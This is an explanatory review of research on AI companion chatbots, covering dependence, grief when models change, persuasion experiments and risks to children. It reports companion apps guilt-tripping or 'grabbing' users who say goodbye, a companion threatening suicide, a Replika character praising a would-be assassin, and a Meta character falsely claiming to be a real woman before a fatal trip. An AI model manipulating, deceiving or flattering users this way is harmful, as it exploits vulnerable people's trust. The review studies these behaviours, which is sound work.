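| Relies on it for comfort or closeness | 178 |
| Gives it authority over feelings or major decisions | 87 |
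| Fears or grieves losing it, or a change in it | 27 |
| Describes it as better than human support or irreplaceable | 16 |
| Says it reduces the need for other people | 5 |
| Reports struggling to stop using it | 1 |

Sharing personal information and treating the AI as a friend make up more than 60% of the instances, and many contented users do both. The behaviours closest to dependence are the least common in the table. Chat logs probably miss many cases, because a user who can't stop has little reason to tell the chatbot so. Most of the logs were also short, and half of the donors contributed 47 messages or fewer. The researchers do not treat any single behaviour as proof of a problem, and they recommend that companies respond to recurring combinations.

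The signs of harm overlap with the signs of reliance because "dependency" is counted as one of the harms, with 19 instances. Negative emotions were the most common harm, with 37. The researchers found no instance of a user becoming isolated, but this is weak reassurance because isolation would be hard to see in a chat log.

Trials can measure the early signs of emotional dependence more systematically. In the study by Kirk and colleagues, people with the warmer versions rated their sadness at the end of conversations 6 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than people with the colder ones. They were also slightly more likely to take their problems to the AI or follow its advice. At the end of the month, 44% of all participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to their model. People who had talked to it repeatedly had about twice the odds of doing so as people who had talked to it only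 once.

The team also found that 23% of participants grew sadder at parting from the AI while enjoying it less. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 given a warm version instead of a cold one, and for every 11 given warm, personal conversations instead of cold, political ones. The team calls this pattern a signal of dependency, but a person can show it without losing control of anything, so the result does not mean that a quarter of users become dependent.

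### Attachment, addiction or neither

In psychology, attachment means a bond with someone a person turns to for comfort, misses when apart and relies on as a secure base. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* argues that people can form this kind of bond with AI companions. It cites the relief from loneliness that companions bring as evidence that they act as a "safe haven", as a parent does for a frightened child. On this view, missing a companion is a normal response to being apart from a source of comfort.

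The objection to calling the bond an attachment is that only part of the pattern fits, and the word may suggest a kind of security that the product doesn't provide. As a human relationship matures, the early excitement tends to fade while mutual understanding deepens. In the British trial, sadness at parting rose by about 2 points a week, but people's sense that the AI understood them fell by nearly as much. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants knew they were about to lose the model, so it may be weak evidence of a lasting bond. A companion also cannot drive someone to hospital or notice that she has stopped eating.

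Addiction is a stronger claim, because it implies that people lose control and carry on despite harm. Some users do describe withdrawal, relapse and lost sleep, and Nguyen and colleagues cite studies of such cases, including problems with schoolwork. But a stronger dose usually makes an addiction worse, while in the British trial attachment peaked with moderately warm models and declined with the warmest. Kirk and colleagues found no overall damage to health either, and they think displacement describes the ordinary risk better. (The typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to the warmth that produced the most attachment.)

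The choice of word also affects what people do about the problem. A doctor who diagnoses addiction may tell a lonely patient to give up the companion, which could remove his main source of comfort without making him less lonely. But a man who has tried five times to delete an app needs more than reassurance that his feelings are natural. Asking what a person has given up for the companion, and whether they can stop using it, is probably more useful than choosing one name for every bond.

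### Grief when the product changes

A companion can disappear, or change character overnight, because of a business decision. When Replika removed erotic role-play in early 2023, many users complained that companions they had known for years had become cold, and some described the change as a bereavement. Users of another app, Soulmate, reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping when it shut down.

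The largest reaction followed changes to ChatGPT, a general chatbot. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the backlash, quotes users who said they were grieving and felt that the company had betrayed them. One wrote to the model, "I wish I got a chance to say goodbye." The protests led OpenAI to bring GPT-4o back temporarily for paying users. Users protested again when OpenAI retired the model in February 2026.

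Many users called the successor GPT models "cold" or "soulless". *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) compared successive models and did not find that empathy was the difference. Users may have missed a familiar way of talking more than any measurable empathy.

Public posts show that the distress was real for some people, but not how many of ChatGPT's users felt it. Their grief doesn't prove that the bond was harmful, since people also grieve when they lose good things, but it does show that they were relying on something they could not keep. Friends die or move away too, but a chatbot's personality can change on the same day for all its users.

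The changes also put two safety aims in conflict. In tests on conversations with delusional users, GPT-4o did much worse than some of the models that replaced it. Keeping it available would have spared attached users a loss but left them with a model more likely to endorse a delusion. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a study of reactions in the first 48 hours after the switch to GPT-5, warns that people may experience even a safety adjustment as losing a close companion. It recommends gradual changes, clear notice and a short period in which both models are available. These steps would give users time to adjust, though a long overlap makes less sense if the old model is dangerous.

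### Who gains and who loses

Some of the most encouraging results come from people who are very lonely or likely to be. *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2025) describes a study of severely lonely students in China. Those who used Replika became less lonely than those who received standard psychological support, and the benefit was still present after five months. They were also less anxious around other people. Participants in a New York pilot with nearly 1,000 older adults reported less loneliness after using a chatbot, though Osmonbekov mentions no comparison group. A six-week study of college students found better well-being among those given a companion designed for wellness.

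These results are compatible with the French trial if the effect depends on what the chatbot replaces. Even a weak substitute for company may help a housebound man with no visitors, but someone who could be eating dinner with her family has more to lose. Dunn compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if you are starving and have nothing else. The bioethicist Nancy Berlinger said the relief that older people get is "not nothing".

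Isolated people may also be at greater risk. With nobody to tell them that a habit has got out of hand, they might spend most evenings with the companion and miss chances to make friends. *Self-Expansion Through AI* cites research in which heavy, dependent use made loneliness worse, particularly for people who already lacked support. The Character.AI users with small social networks also fared badly. But Ibrahim and colleagues looked for stronger effects of flattery on people with weaker social ties and found none. Dunn says nobody yet knows whether chatbots help or harm severely lonely people.

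This uncertainty matters for social inequality. Human company takes time and often money, whereas basic conversation with most AI companions is free. De Freitas and colleagues point out that this could help people who live in remote places or can't easily leave home. It could also give care providers a reason to replace weekly visits with an app. Poorer people might then have only a chatbot, while well-off people use one alongside their friends, therapists and carers.

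Companions could widen the gap between isolated and well-connected people even if each conversation affected everyone in the same way. In the 12-month study, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, so any small harm from use would fall mostly on them. If companions help isolated people, the same pattern of use would narrow the gap. A trial could test this by offering severely lonely people a companion, regular visits from a person, or neither at first, and following them for a year.

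## How a companion can persuade and manipulate its user

A companion that someone talks to every evening can influence what that person believes, buys and does. Some of this influence is welcome, as when a companion persuades a nervous man to see a dentist. The main worry is manipulation, which means influencing someone by deceiving them or exploiting their emotions or weaknesses instead of giving them reasons.

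Suppose Tom pays monthly for a companion called Maya and mentions that he may cancel. Maya could reply that he has opened the app only twice this month and that the free version would cover that, which gives him a reason he can check. It could instead try to persuade him to stay by reminding him how much he enjoyed their voice calls, which only subscribers get. This favours one side, but openly and with true facts. Telling him that it will sit alone in the dark if he goes would be manipulation, because the claim is false and works only through his guilt.

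An emotional appeal can also be a good reason. If Tom's father is dying, a warning that Tom may regret not visiting him appeals to his emotions and gives him a good reason to go. A rough test is whether the message should still move Tom once he understands how it works. The free version still suits him after he learns why Maya mentioned it, so that message passes. The message about sitting in the dark fails because nobody is sitting there. As with other harmful replies, a companion can send a manipulative message without anyone at the company having planned it.

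### What a companion has that an advertisement lacks

A companion has often gained some of its user's trust before it recommends anything, whereas an advertisement usually comes from a stranger and is over in seconds. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), people used a new chatbot for everyday tasks such as planning trips. Over four weeks, their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5, a small increase that left it above their trust in AI generally. Trust matters because people discount a source they think has an agenda. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports this effect for ChatGPT.

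A companion may also have months of notes on a user's debts, quarrels and fears, and can bring one up when it will hurt most. The user may tell it about money worries directly, late at night, whereas an advertiser has to guess who has them. If a suggestion fails, the companion can make it again a few days later in another form.

Some users also fear losing the relationship. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, active Replika users rated their companion as closer and more supportive than a close friend. They expected to mourn it more than any other technology in the study, though less than a pet. A hint that the relationship is in danger may put more pressure on someone this attached than any argument would.

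### How companion apps answer a goodbye

The clearest evidence of manipulation comes from how companion apps respond when users try to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) first measured how often people say goodbye to a chatbot. In three sets of chat records, between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations contained a farewell, and the share passed 50% among the longest ones. The most engaged users therefore give an app the most chances to respond to a goodbye.

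The team then tested six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a character and then said it was leaving. Two of the researchers read the 1,200 replies, 200 from each app, and sorted the manipulative ones into six types. The most common was a complaint that the user was leaving too soon (34.2% of manipulative replies). Others implied that leaving would hurt the character (21.1%), pressed the user with questions (19.8%) or hinted that the user would miss something (15.5%). In 13.4% the character held the user back, for example by describing itself grabbing the user's arm, and in 3.2% it ignored the goodbye and continued the conversation.

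PolyBuzz gave a manipulative reply 59% of the time, Talkie 57%, Replika 31%, Character.AI 26.5% and Chai 13.5%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never did. The average for the first five apps was 37.4%. (The paper's abstract gives 43% for all six, but the counts in its results work out at 31%.)

Flourish shows that a companion can let users leave without manipulating them. Why the other five apps manipulate users is less clear. Companies that earn more from longer use have a motive, but the rate of manipulation does not closely follow the business model. Chai carried advertisements and had the lowest rate of the five, while Replika carried none and manipulated users more than twice as often. The researchers do not know whether the manipulative replies come from deliberate instructions, tuning or the model's general tendencies.

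To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Each participant received a randomly chosen reply and could then leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a later experiment, another 1,137 people read one of these exchanges, imagined being the user and rated how much they would want to stop using the app.

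| Reply to the goodbye in the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues | Average seconds stayed | Average messages sent | Wish to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint that it has one more thing to tell the user | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
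| Claims to exist only for the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people in the conversation longer. The hint did so by making them curious, and the other replies did so partly by making them angry enough to answer back. None of the tactics worked by making the conversation more enjoyable. Feeling guilty made no measurable difference, perhaps because people feel little obligation to a character they met 15 minutes earlier.

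Some of the effect comes from ordinary conversational habits, since a promise of one more thing invites the user to ask what it is, while a polite farewell needs no answer. The researchers read 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, and in 75.4% the user repeated that they were leaving. In 42.8% the user was polite about it, and one person whose arm the character had "grabbed" offered to come back after eight in the evening. Even the most effective reply kept people for less than two minutes on average. The delay would matter more if it happened every night or to someone already up too late, but the experiments did not follow anyone beyond one session.

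Companies could lose customers because of this anger. People who read the coercive or needy replies were more inclined to quit the app, warn others about it and think the company deserved a lawsuit. One participant in the first experiment posted Jessie's reply on Reddit, where others called the companion "clingy" and compared it to abusive partners. But the hint kept people longest and produced no significant backlash, so a company that tracked only complaints and cancellations would have no reason to remove it, even though readers rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye.

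De Freitas told Tech Policy Press that people are poor at noticing this kind of manipulation (Karpas, 2026, *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*). Noticing it seems to help, since curiosity has less influence on people who perceive an intention to manipulate them, according to HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), an announcement of a talk on the research.

Companions behave similarly in long relationships. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25, and 13 of them shared parts of their chats. Companions coaxed users to stay, claimed to need their care and pressed for more intimacy. One companion threatened suicide when its user suggested breaking up. The sample is too small and self-selected to show how often this happens, but it does show that companions use these tactics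 on long-term users as well as on strangers in an experiment.

*Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, by Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, names the wider category of designs that exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships, so that they serve the product's interests instead of their own. One interviewee's companion would interrupt a cheerful chat with "Don't abandon me". The app let the user generate a different reply, but doing so felt like ignoring someone in distress. Many people find it hard to be rude to a character, which makes such an appeal harder to dismiss than a pop-up window.

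### What the political experiments found

The largest experiments on persuasion by chatbots tested general models, not companions, on political issues. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) reports on 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, and most then discussed it with one of 19 models instructed to change their minds. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted about nine minutes on average. Participants then rated the statement again, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation.

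A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. Telling it to focus on facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 points. Two techniques from research on human persuasion, appealing to the listener's moral values and drawing out personal experiences, were less effective than telling the model only to be persuasive. Between 36% and 42% of the effect of conversations with GPT-4o remained a month later.

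Personalisation added only 0.43 points. Each extra factual claim in a conversation was associated with a gain of about 0.30 points, so two more claims went with a larger gain than personalisation produced. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. These results go against the view that tailoring messages to individuals works, which most scholars hold according to *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*.

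These experiments do not settle the question for companions, however. Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models a participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and in some versions nine facts such as age and political party. A companion may have a year of personal conversations with its user. It could also use them to choose a moment when the user is easier to persuade. The experiments did not test this, since the survey set the time of every conversation.

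When one version of GPT-4o concentrated on facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told a Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more convincing. A model that makes 25 claims in nine minutes may run out of true ones, and few users can check them all during the conversation.

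Even a small model can be persuasive. Researchers trained a scorer to predict which reply would change a person's mind most, then had a small Llama model write at least 12 replies at each turn and send the one with the highest score. This raised the model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9. Chai Research had used almost the same method to make conversations longer, so a small companion company could probably use it to influence users' opinions or purchases instead.

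*Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots that argued for a leading candidate in the 2024 American election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. The chatbots changed people's preferences more than video advertisements usually do in studies. Nature Asia (2025), the publisher's news service, points out that participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether the effects would carry over to a real campaign.

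Velez and colleagues tested persuasion in more ordinary conditions. In August 2026, they randomly split 3,160 American voters into three groups, after the voters had spent four weeks getting used to a new chatbot. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued in passing against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever this fit naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them finished with a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against the user's view.

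The open conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, and the eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved them by 0.034. If the policy had been on a ballot, the open conversation would have shifted about 21% of votes and the hidden persuasion about 1%, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

One reason is that the subject rarely came up. Only 60% of the hidden-persuasion group ever had a conversation that mentioned basic income, and that was after the researchers had added news stories and suggested topics to encourage it. A simple formula shows how much this matters:

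average effect on everyone = share of people reached × effect on those reached

If the chatbot had no effect on people it never reached, its effect on those it did reach was about 0.057 (0.034 divided by 0.60). That is still only a sixth of the effect of the open conversation, probably because a passing remark gives someone much less to think about than a sustained argument.

The result is reassuring about hidden political messages in a general assistant, but less so about companions. Companions often discuss subjects that users raise every day, such as their partner, job or money, so they have frequent chances to influence the user. They have another chance whenever a conversation ends.

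Telling people what to expect may offer some protection. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) compared participants who read a general warning before a model tried to change their minds with participants who did not, and found that the intervention helped. Some participants in one of the experiments also received information about the particular model's motives.

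### Whether an emotional bond makes persuasion stronger

There is little direct evidence on whether a companion's warmth makes it more persuasive. A good test would give people either a warm or a cold companion for several weeks, then have both companions make the same argument and compare how much users' opinions changed. No published trial appears to have done this.

A four-week British trial by Kirk and colleagues randomly varied the AI's warmth. Warmth increased people's reliance on the AI, measured by how likely they were to take their problems to it or follow its advice, by only 2.7 points on a 100-point scale. They did not find the warmer versions more helpful. The topic of conversation had a larger effect. People assigned to personal topics scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than those assigned to politics, and the gap grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth.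 Part of that gap is unsurprising, since conversations about government policy contain little advice that people could act on.

Participants' beliefs about whether AI is conscious also shifted over the month. A relationship with a chatbot may therefore change what people believe about chatbots, even if the chatbot never argues for those beliefs. This does not mean that it would also change how they vote or spend.

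Other findings suggest that a chatbot can influence people without a bond. In a second experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, the hint of one more thing worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. That difference is too small to tell us much about people who have had a companion for a year. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that short chats shifted people's moral judgements even though they liked the persuading chatbot no more than a neutral one and found it no more convincing. The researchers conclude that participants were unaware of the influence. With only 53 people in that comparison, the study could have missed a modest difference in how likeable or convincing people found the two chatbots.

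Individual accounts show companions changing how users see themselves. One woman told Hiniker and colleagues that she had confessed to her AI boyfriend that she gives up easily. The chatbot replied that giving up meant taking responsibility for herself, and she now regards giving up as "a really smart thing to do". In chats that Nguyen and colleagues studied, a user kept asking a character called Psychologist for advice about a girl he liked. Both users trusted their chatbots, but they might have accepted the same advice from a stranger, a magazine or a search engine.

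A bond with a companion probably makes people ask it for advice more often and more willing to follow that advice. It is unknown whether the bond also makes a given argument more convincing.

### Selling and advertising

Companies are more likely to use this influence for selling than for politics, because selling already earns them money. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes an experiment in which people chose from a set of products, one in five of which was sponsored.

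| How people met the sponsored products | Share who chose one |
|---|---|
| Expected by chance | 20% |
| Placed among search results | 22.4% |
| Placed among a chatbot's suggestions | 26.8% |
| Actively promoted by a chatbot | 61.2% |

Placing a product in a chat made little difference to how many people chose it, but having the chatbot argue for it nearly tripled the share who did, compared with search. Even when the researchers told participants at the start that the chatbot would promote some products, more than half still chose a sponsored one. Telling people about the promotion may therefore make a sales pitch honest without making it much less persuasive. The chatbot was a shopping assistant, so nobody knows whether a companion would sell more.

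So far, companions mostly sell more access to themselves. Some users in research by Hiniker and colleagues said their companion had accused them of not really loving it or of being interested in someone else. The quarrel used up their free messages, and they then had to pay or watch advertisements to continue it. Someone who has just been accused of not caring has a strong reason to pay to reply. The accounts do not show that any company designed the quarrels for this purpose.

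General-purpose chatbots can have a similar effect. One user wrote to ChatGPT, "i hate how you frickin seduce me into thinking of resubscribing to you."

Chen and Hiniker describe a precedent from dating apps, in which Match Group used notifications hinting that someone was interested to draw people into paid subscriptions. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, obtained a permanent order restricting Match Group's deceptive advertising. The interest in those notifications supposedly came from another person, whereas a companion company supplies both the message and the character that expresses affection.

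### Promises about privacy

Companions also persuade people to reveal personal information. Hiniker and colleagues found that chatbots praised users for opening up, treated ordinary remarks as brave confessions and promised, "I won't judge you or tell anyone." A chatbot cannot keep the promise not to tell anyone, because the company stores the conversation and may use or share it.

*Trust Me Over My Privacy Policy* (Ragab, Mannan and Youssef, 2024) compared what romantic chatbots told users about privacy with the apps' written policies and found that the two could contradict each other.

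A character playing a loving partner will probably promise a nervous user that their secrets are safe, unless the company puts its privacy policy in the system prompt. If the user then discloses something because of that false assurance, the exchange fits the definition of manipulation.

Intimate data could make later persuasion more effective. A seller who knows that someone drinks when lonely, or spends freely after a quarrel, can time an offer to those moments. The small effect of personalisation in the political experiments is only slightly reassuring, because those models used personal data to choose arguments, and people may buy on impulse without being given an argument.

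### Two men who acted on a companion's messages

On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, who was 19, entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow and told police that he had come to kill the Queen. Earlier that month he had begun talking to a Replika companion he called Sarai, and he exchanged more than 5,000 messages with it, many of them sexual. According to messages read in court, when he said he was an assassin, Sarai replied that it was impressed. When he described his purpose, it called this wise and told him he could succeed. Chail pleaded guilty, and in October 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years in custody, beginning in a psychiatric hospital.

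Sarai did not give him the idea. He had already applied for military and police jobs in the hope of getting close to the royal family, and the judge found that his homicidal thoughts came before his psychosis. But Sarai, a character he believed he loved, gave him approval night after night, without offering any argument that he could have weighed or rejected. The court did not have to decide whether he would have gone to Windsor without the companion, and his earlier plans suggest that he might have.

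In the second case, the chatbot itself gave the user a reason to act. Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired cook from New Jersey, had been cognitively impaired since a stroke. In March 2025 he was exchanging flirtatious messages on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot character created by Meta. Reuters saw the messages and reported that August that the character had repeatedly assured him it was a real woman. It invited him to visit and gave an address in New York and a door code. His family tried to stop him, but he hurried out in the evening to catch a train, fell in a car park and severely injured his head and neck. He died three days later. Meta declined to comment to Reuters on his death.

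The old man could have fallen on any journey, but he made this one only to meet a woman who did not exist. A model can invent an invitation and an address as easily as it can invent a medical licence number.

The chat carried a notice that AI had generated the messages, but according to Reuters the character's first few texts pushed it off the screen. Michal Luria, who studies chatbots at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Karpas that very few users are unaware that they are talking to AI, and that knowing it does not change how their brains respond. Wongbandue seems to have been one of the few who could not keep in mind that he was talking to AI. He needed a character that told him it was a chatbot whenever he asked.

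## Effects on the development of children and adolescents

Two 14-year-old friends, Priya and Ella, stop speaking because Ella has passed on a secret. To make up, Priya has to say that she is hurt, hear Ella's side, judge from her face whether she is sorry, and get through several miserable days without knowing how it will end. If she takes the quarrel to an AI companion instead, it responds with sympathy at once. It will discuss the quarrel for as long as she wants, never objects to her version and needs nothing from her. Priya may feel better but learn less about repairing a friendship.

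An adult who did the same would usually have been through many such quarrels already, but a teenager hasn't, so a companion could stop her from ever learning a skill that the adult already has. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026), a review for clinicians, also gives a biological reason for concern: adolescents are especially sensitive to emotion and to their peers, while the brain networks that support self-control are still maturing.

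Researchers have observed some steps in this process and only inferred others.

| What young people are learning | How a companion could interfere | Observed so far | Still inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling conflict | It tends to agree and never needs an apology | After one conversation with a sycophantic AI, people in conflicts were less willing to accept responsibility | Teenagers become worse at settling quarrels |
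| Reading other people | It has no face, mood or needs to notice | Nothing direct | Less practice leads to less skill |
| Regulating emotion | It offers comfort at any hour | Anxious and depressed adolescents later became more dependent on AI | They learn fewer ways to cope alone |
| Forming an identity | It affirms whatever self the user presents | Young users describe exploring identities with companions | Constant affirmation distorts how they see themselves |
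| Setting sexual boundaries | A character may agree to anything, or ignore a refusal | Some minors take part in sexual role-play with chatbots | They expect the same of human partners |

The last column contains the actual developmental harms, and no study has followed young people for long enough to test them.

Indirect evidence suggests that a companion could influence teenagers for good as well as ill. Nagata and colleagues describe research in which adolescents took more risks when an on-screen character encouraged risk-taking, and fewer when the character discouraged it. Classroom studies show how AI can displace social practice. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth* (Saha, Yu and Wang, 2026), a review of 100 studies, reports that students who worked with AI "peers" felt less cohesive as a group. In other classrooms, children asked the AI questions that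 they might have asked a classmate, and quiet students asked their teachers even fewer questions than before. These were learning tools, though, and a companion used at home may displace different things.

### Young children and AI toys

A teenager usually knows that a chatbot is software, but a young child may think it is alive. In a 2012 experiment led by Peter Kahn, 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15 spent about 15 minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie, which a hidden operator controlled. An adult then interrupted their game and put the robot in a closet while it protested that it was scared. Most of the children believed that Robovie had feelings, and just over half thought it was wrong to shut it away. The 15-year-olds were less likely than the younger children to think it had a mind.

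Most children who own a talking teddy bear are much younger than nine, and they probably find the distinction even harder. AI toys put a language model inside a soft toy or small robot, and some makers sell them for children as young as three. The toy can use the child's name and answer questions, which makes it more convincing than a doll with recorded phrases.

The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested several AI toys in 2025 and found that some acted dismayed when the tester said it was time to leave, much as companion apps do with adults. A bear called Kumma, which ran on GPT-4o, talked about sexual topics and told testers where to find knives and matches. Its maker, FoloToy, withdrew it and resumed sales after a safety review. The testers were adults who sometimes pressed the toys for a long time, so the results show what the toys could say but not what children usually hear.

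Harm to development is harder to establish. Children have always talked to dolls and imaginary friends, and this is normal. A child with a doll supplies both sides of the conversation, so she has to imagine what somebody else might want. An AI toy supplies the other side itself, so it may give her less practice at taking another person's point of view, although this too is an inference. A toy that speaks aloud has one advantage over a chatbot on a phone, because a parent in the same room can hear it.

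Children also use ordinary chatbots well before their teens. Common Sense Media (2026) surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 and found that 86% used AI of some kind. More than four in ten said no parent or guardian had ever talked to them about AI safety.

### Why one survey found 72% and another 9%

The most widely quoted figure on teenagers and AI companions comes from the Common Sense Media report *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025). Robb and Mann surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025. Of these, 72% had used an AI companion at least once, 52% used one at least a few times a month, and 13% used one daily.

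The Pew Research Center asked 1,458 teenagers which chatbots they used. Only 9% used Character.AI, while 59% used ChatGPT (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025, *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025*). Among teenagers in households with incomes below $75,000, 14% used Character.AI, compared with 7% in richer households.

The gap exists mainly because Robb and Mann asked about a kind of use, whereas Pew asked about particular products. Robb and Mann told teenagers that companions were "like digital friends or characters" and that using ChatGPT or Claude as a companion also counted. One of their examples was chatting about "anything on your mind". They also counted anyone who had used a companion even once.

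Even so, the 72% of teenagers who told Robb and Mann that they had used a companion looks high, because only 64% in Pew's survey used any chatbot for any purpose. Many of the 72% were probably thinking of ordinary chatbot use. Of Robb and Mann's whole sample, 46% described companions as a tool or program.

The two surveys' results are much closer on personal use. Robb and Mann found that 12% of teenagers used companions for emotional or mental health support. McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *How Teens Use and View AI*, give the same figure for teenagers in the Pew survey who had used chatbots for emotional support or advice. In another 2026 survey, 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had asked chatbots for help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier, according to HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 young people turn to AI chatbots* (2026). Its sample includes young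 adults, so it isn't directly comparable with the other two.

### What teenagers say about their companions

Robb and Mann put some questions to every teenager and others only to those who had used a companion.

| Answer in the survey by Robb and Mann | Share | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Trust its information or advice "quite a bit" or "completely" | 23% | All teenagers |
| Trust it only a little or not at all | 50% | All teenagers |
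| Find the conversations at least as satisfying as those with friends | 31% | All teenagers |
| Have felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did | 34% | Users |
| Have discussed something serious with a companion instead of a person | 33% | Users |
| Have used in real life a social skill practised with a companion | 39% | Users |
| Spend more time with companions than with friends | 6% | Users |

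The figures for trust and satisfaction include the 28% who had never used a companion, so they partly measure what teenagers imagine these conversations are like. Trust was higher at ages 13 and 14 (27%) than at ages 15 to 17 (20%). Most of the discomfort was occasional, with 6% of users reporting it often, but reports of discomfort miss unsuitable conversations that teenagers enjoy.

Among users, 80% spent more time with friends than with companions, so companions do not usually seem to displace friends. The 6% who spent less time with friends are more worrying, but they amount to about 45 of the teenagers surveyed, or 4% of the whole sample, too few to study closely. The survey also can't show whether the companion drew them away from friends or they had few friends to begin with.

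Common Sense Media campaigns on the issue and said when it announced the survey that it supports legislation to ban companions for minors. The survey's findings are more moderate than that campaign might suggest. Robb told NPR in *Most teens have used AI to flirt and chat* (2025) that companions designed to promote well-being "might be a different conversation".

### Reports that chatbots encouraged harm

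A larger survey, by Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin of the Cyberbullying Research Center, asked 3,466 Americans aged 13 to 17 about 13 kinds of harmful experience. According to Florida Atlantic University's *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily*, 60.2% had used a conversational chatbot. Nearly a third said a chatbot had asked for personal information in a way that made them uncomfortable, and 23% had felt manipulated or pressured. Gallagher's *Setting Boundaries for AI Companions* (2026) reports that 13% to 15% had seen messages promoting self-harm or suicide.

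The university describes the 47.1% who reported at least one harm in one place as a share of chatbot users and in another as a share of all the teenagers surveyed. Gallagher says users, which makes more sense because someone who has never used a chatbot can't have had a bad experience with one. If the percentages do refer to users, 28% of all teenagers had experienced at least one of the harms, and 8% to 9% had seen messages promoting self-harm or suicide. Even these lower figures would mean a very large number of young people.

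Other answers in this survey are much higher than those in earlier ones. The table converts them to shares of all teenagers.

| Personal use | Robb and Mann | Pew | Hinduja and Patchin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 12% | 12% | 30% |
| Friendship | 9% | Not reported | 36% |
| Romance | 8% | Not reported | More than 20% |

Some of the difference may come from the wording of the questions or growing use. But wording alone seems unlikely to quadruple the share of teenagers who say they use a chatbot for friendship, so the figures for harm may also be too high.

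Joke answers could explain part of this. Some teenagers choose extreme answers in surveys for fun, which has the greatest effect on figures for rare experiences. Suppose that 10% of users had really received encouragement to self-harm, and that 5% of respondents said yes to every question:

reported rate = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 14.5%

This example shows only that a few careless or joking respondents can make a large difference, and there is no evidence that 5% of this sample answered that way. Boys, 13-year-olds and heterosexual teenagers reported more harm than others. The researchers found the result for heterosexual teenagers counterintuitive, because earlier studies had found greater online risks among LGBTQ+ teenagers. They suggest that the youngest users could also be in more danger.

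Self-reports are also weak evidence because researchers can't see what the chatbot wrote. One teenager might count a character's dark remark in a horror story as encouragement, while another might not recognise real encouragement because it sounded sympathetic. In tests with simulated teenagers, some chatbots endorsed dangerous plans, so these reports are plausible even if the exact percentages are doubtful.

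### What young people type

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by recording what children write. *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* (Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues, 2026) analysed text that 3,363 young people typed into 88 AI apps between January and September 2025. Their parents had installed Aura, a paid monitoring app with an optional keyboard that records keystrokes. A language model sorted the text by theme, and the researchers checked the results against their own coding of 360 records.

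The unit of analysis was an "app-day", meaning everything one person typed into one app in a day. The number of app-days per user for each theme shows how often people returned to it.

| Theme in the study by Maheux and colleagues | Share of young users | Average app-days per user with that theme |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI as a tool, such as for homework | 83.1% | 9.4 |
| Friendly conversation | 25.3% | 3.1 |
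| Violence, including in stories | 20.9% | 9.2 |
| Sexual role-play | 16.2% | 11.8 |
| Romantic role-play | 14.8% | 7.1 |
| Support for sadness, anxiety or loneliness | 12.4% | 3.1 |

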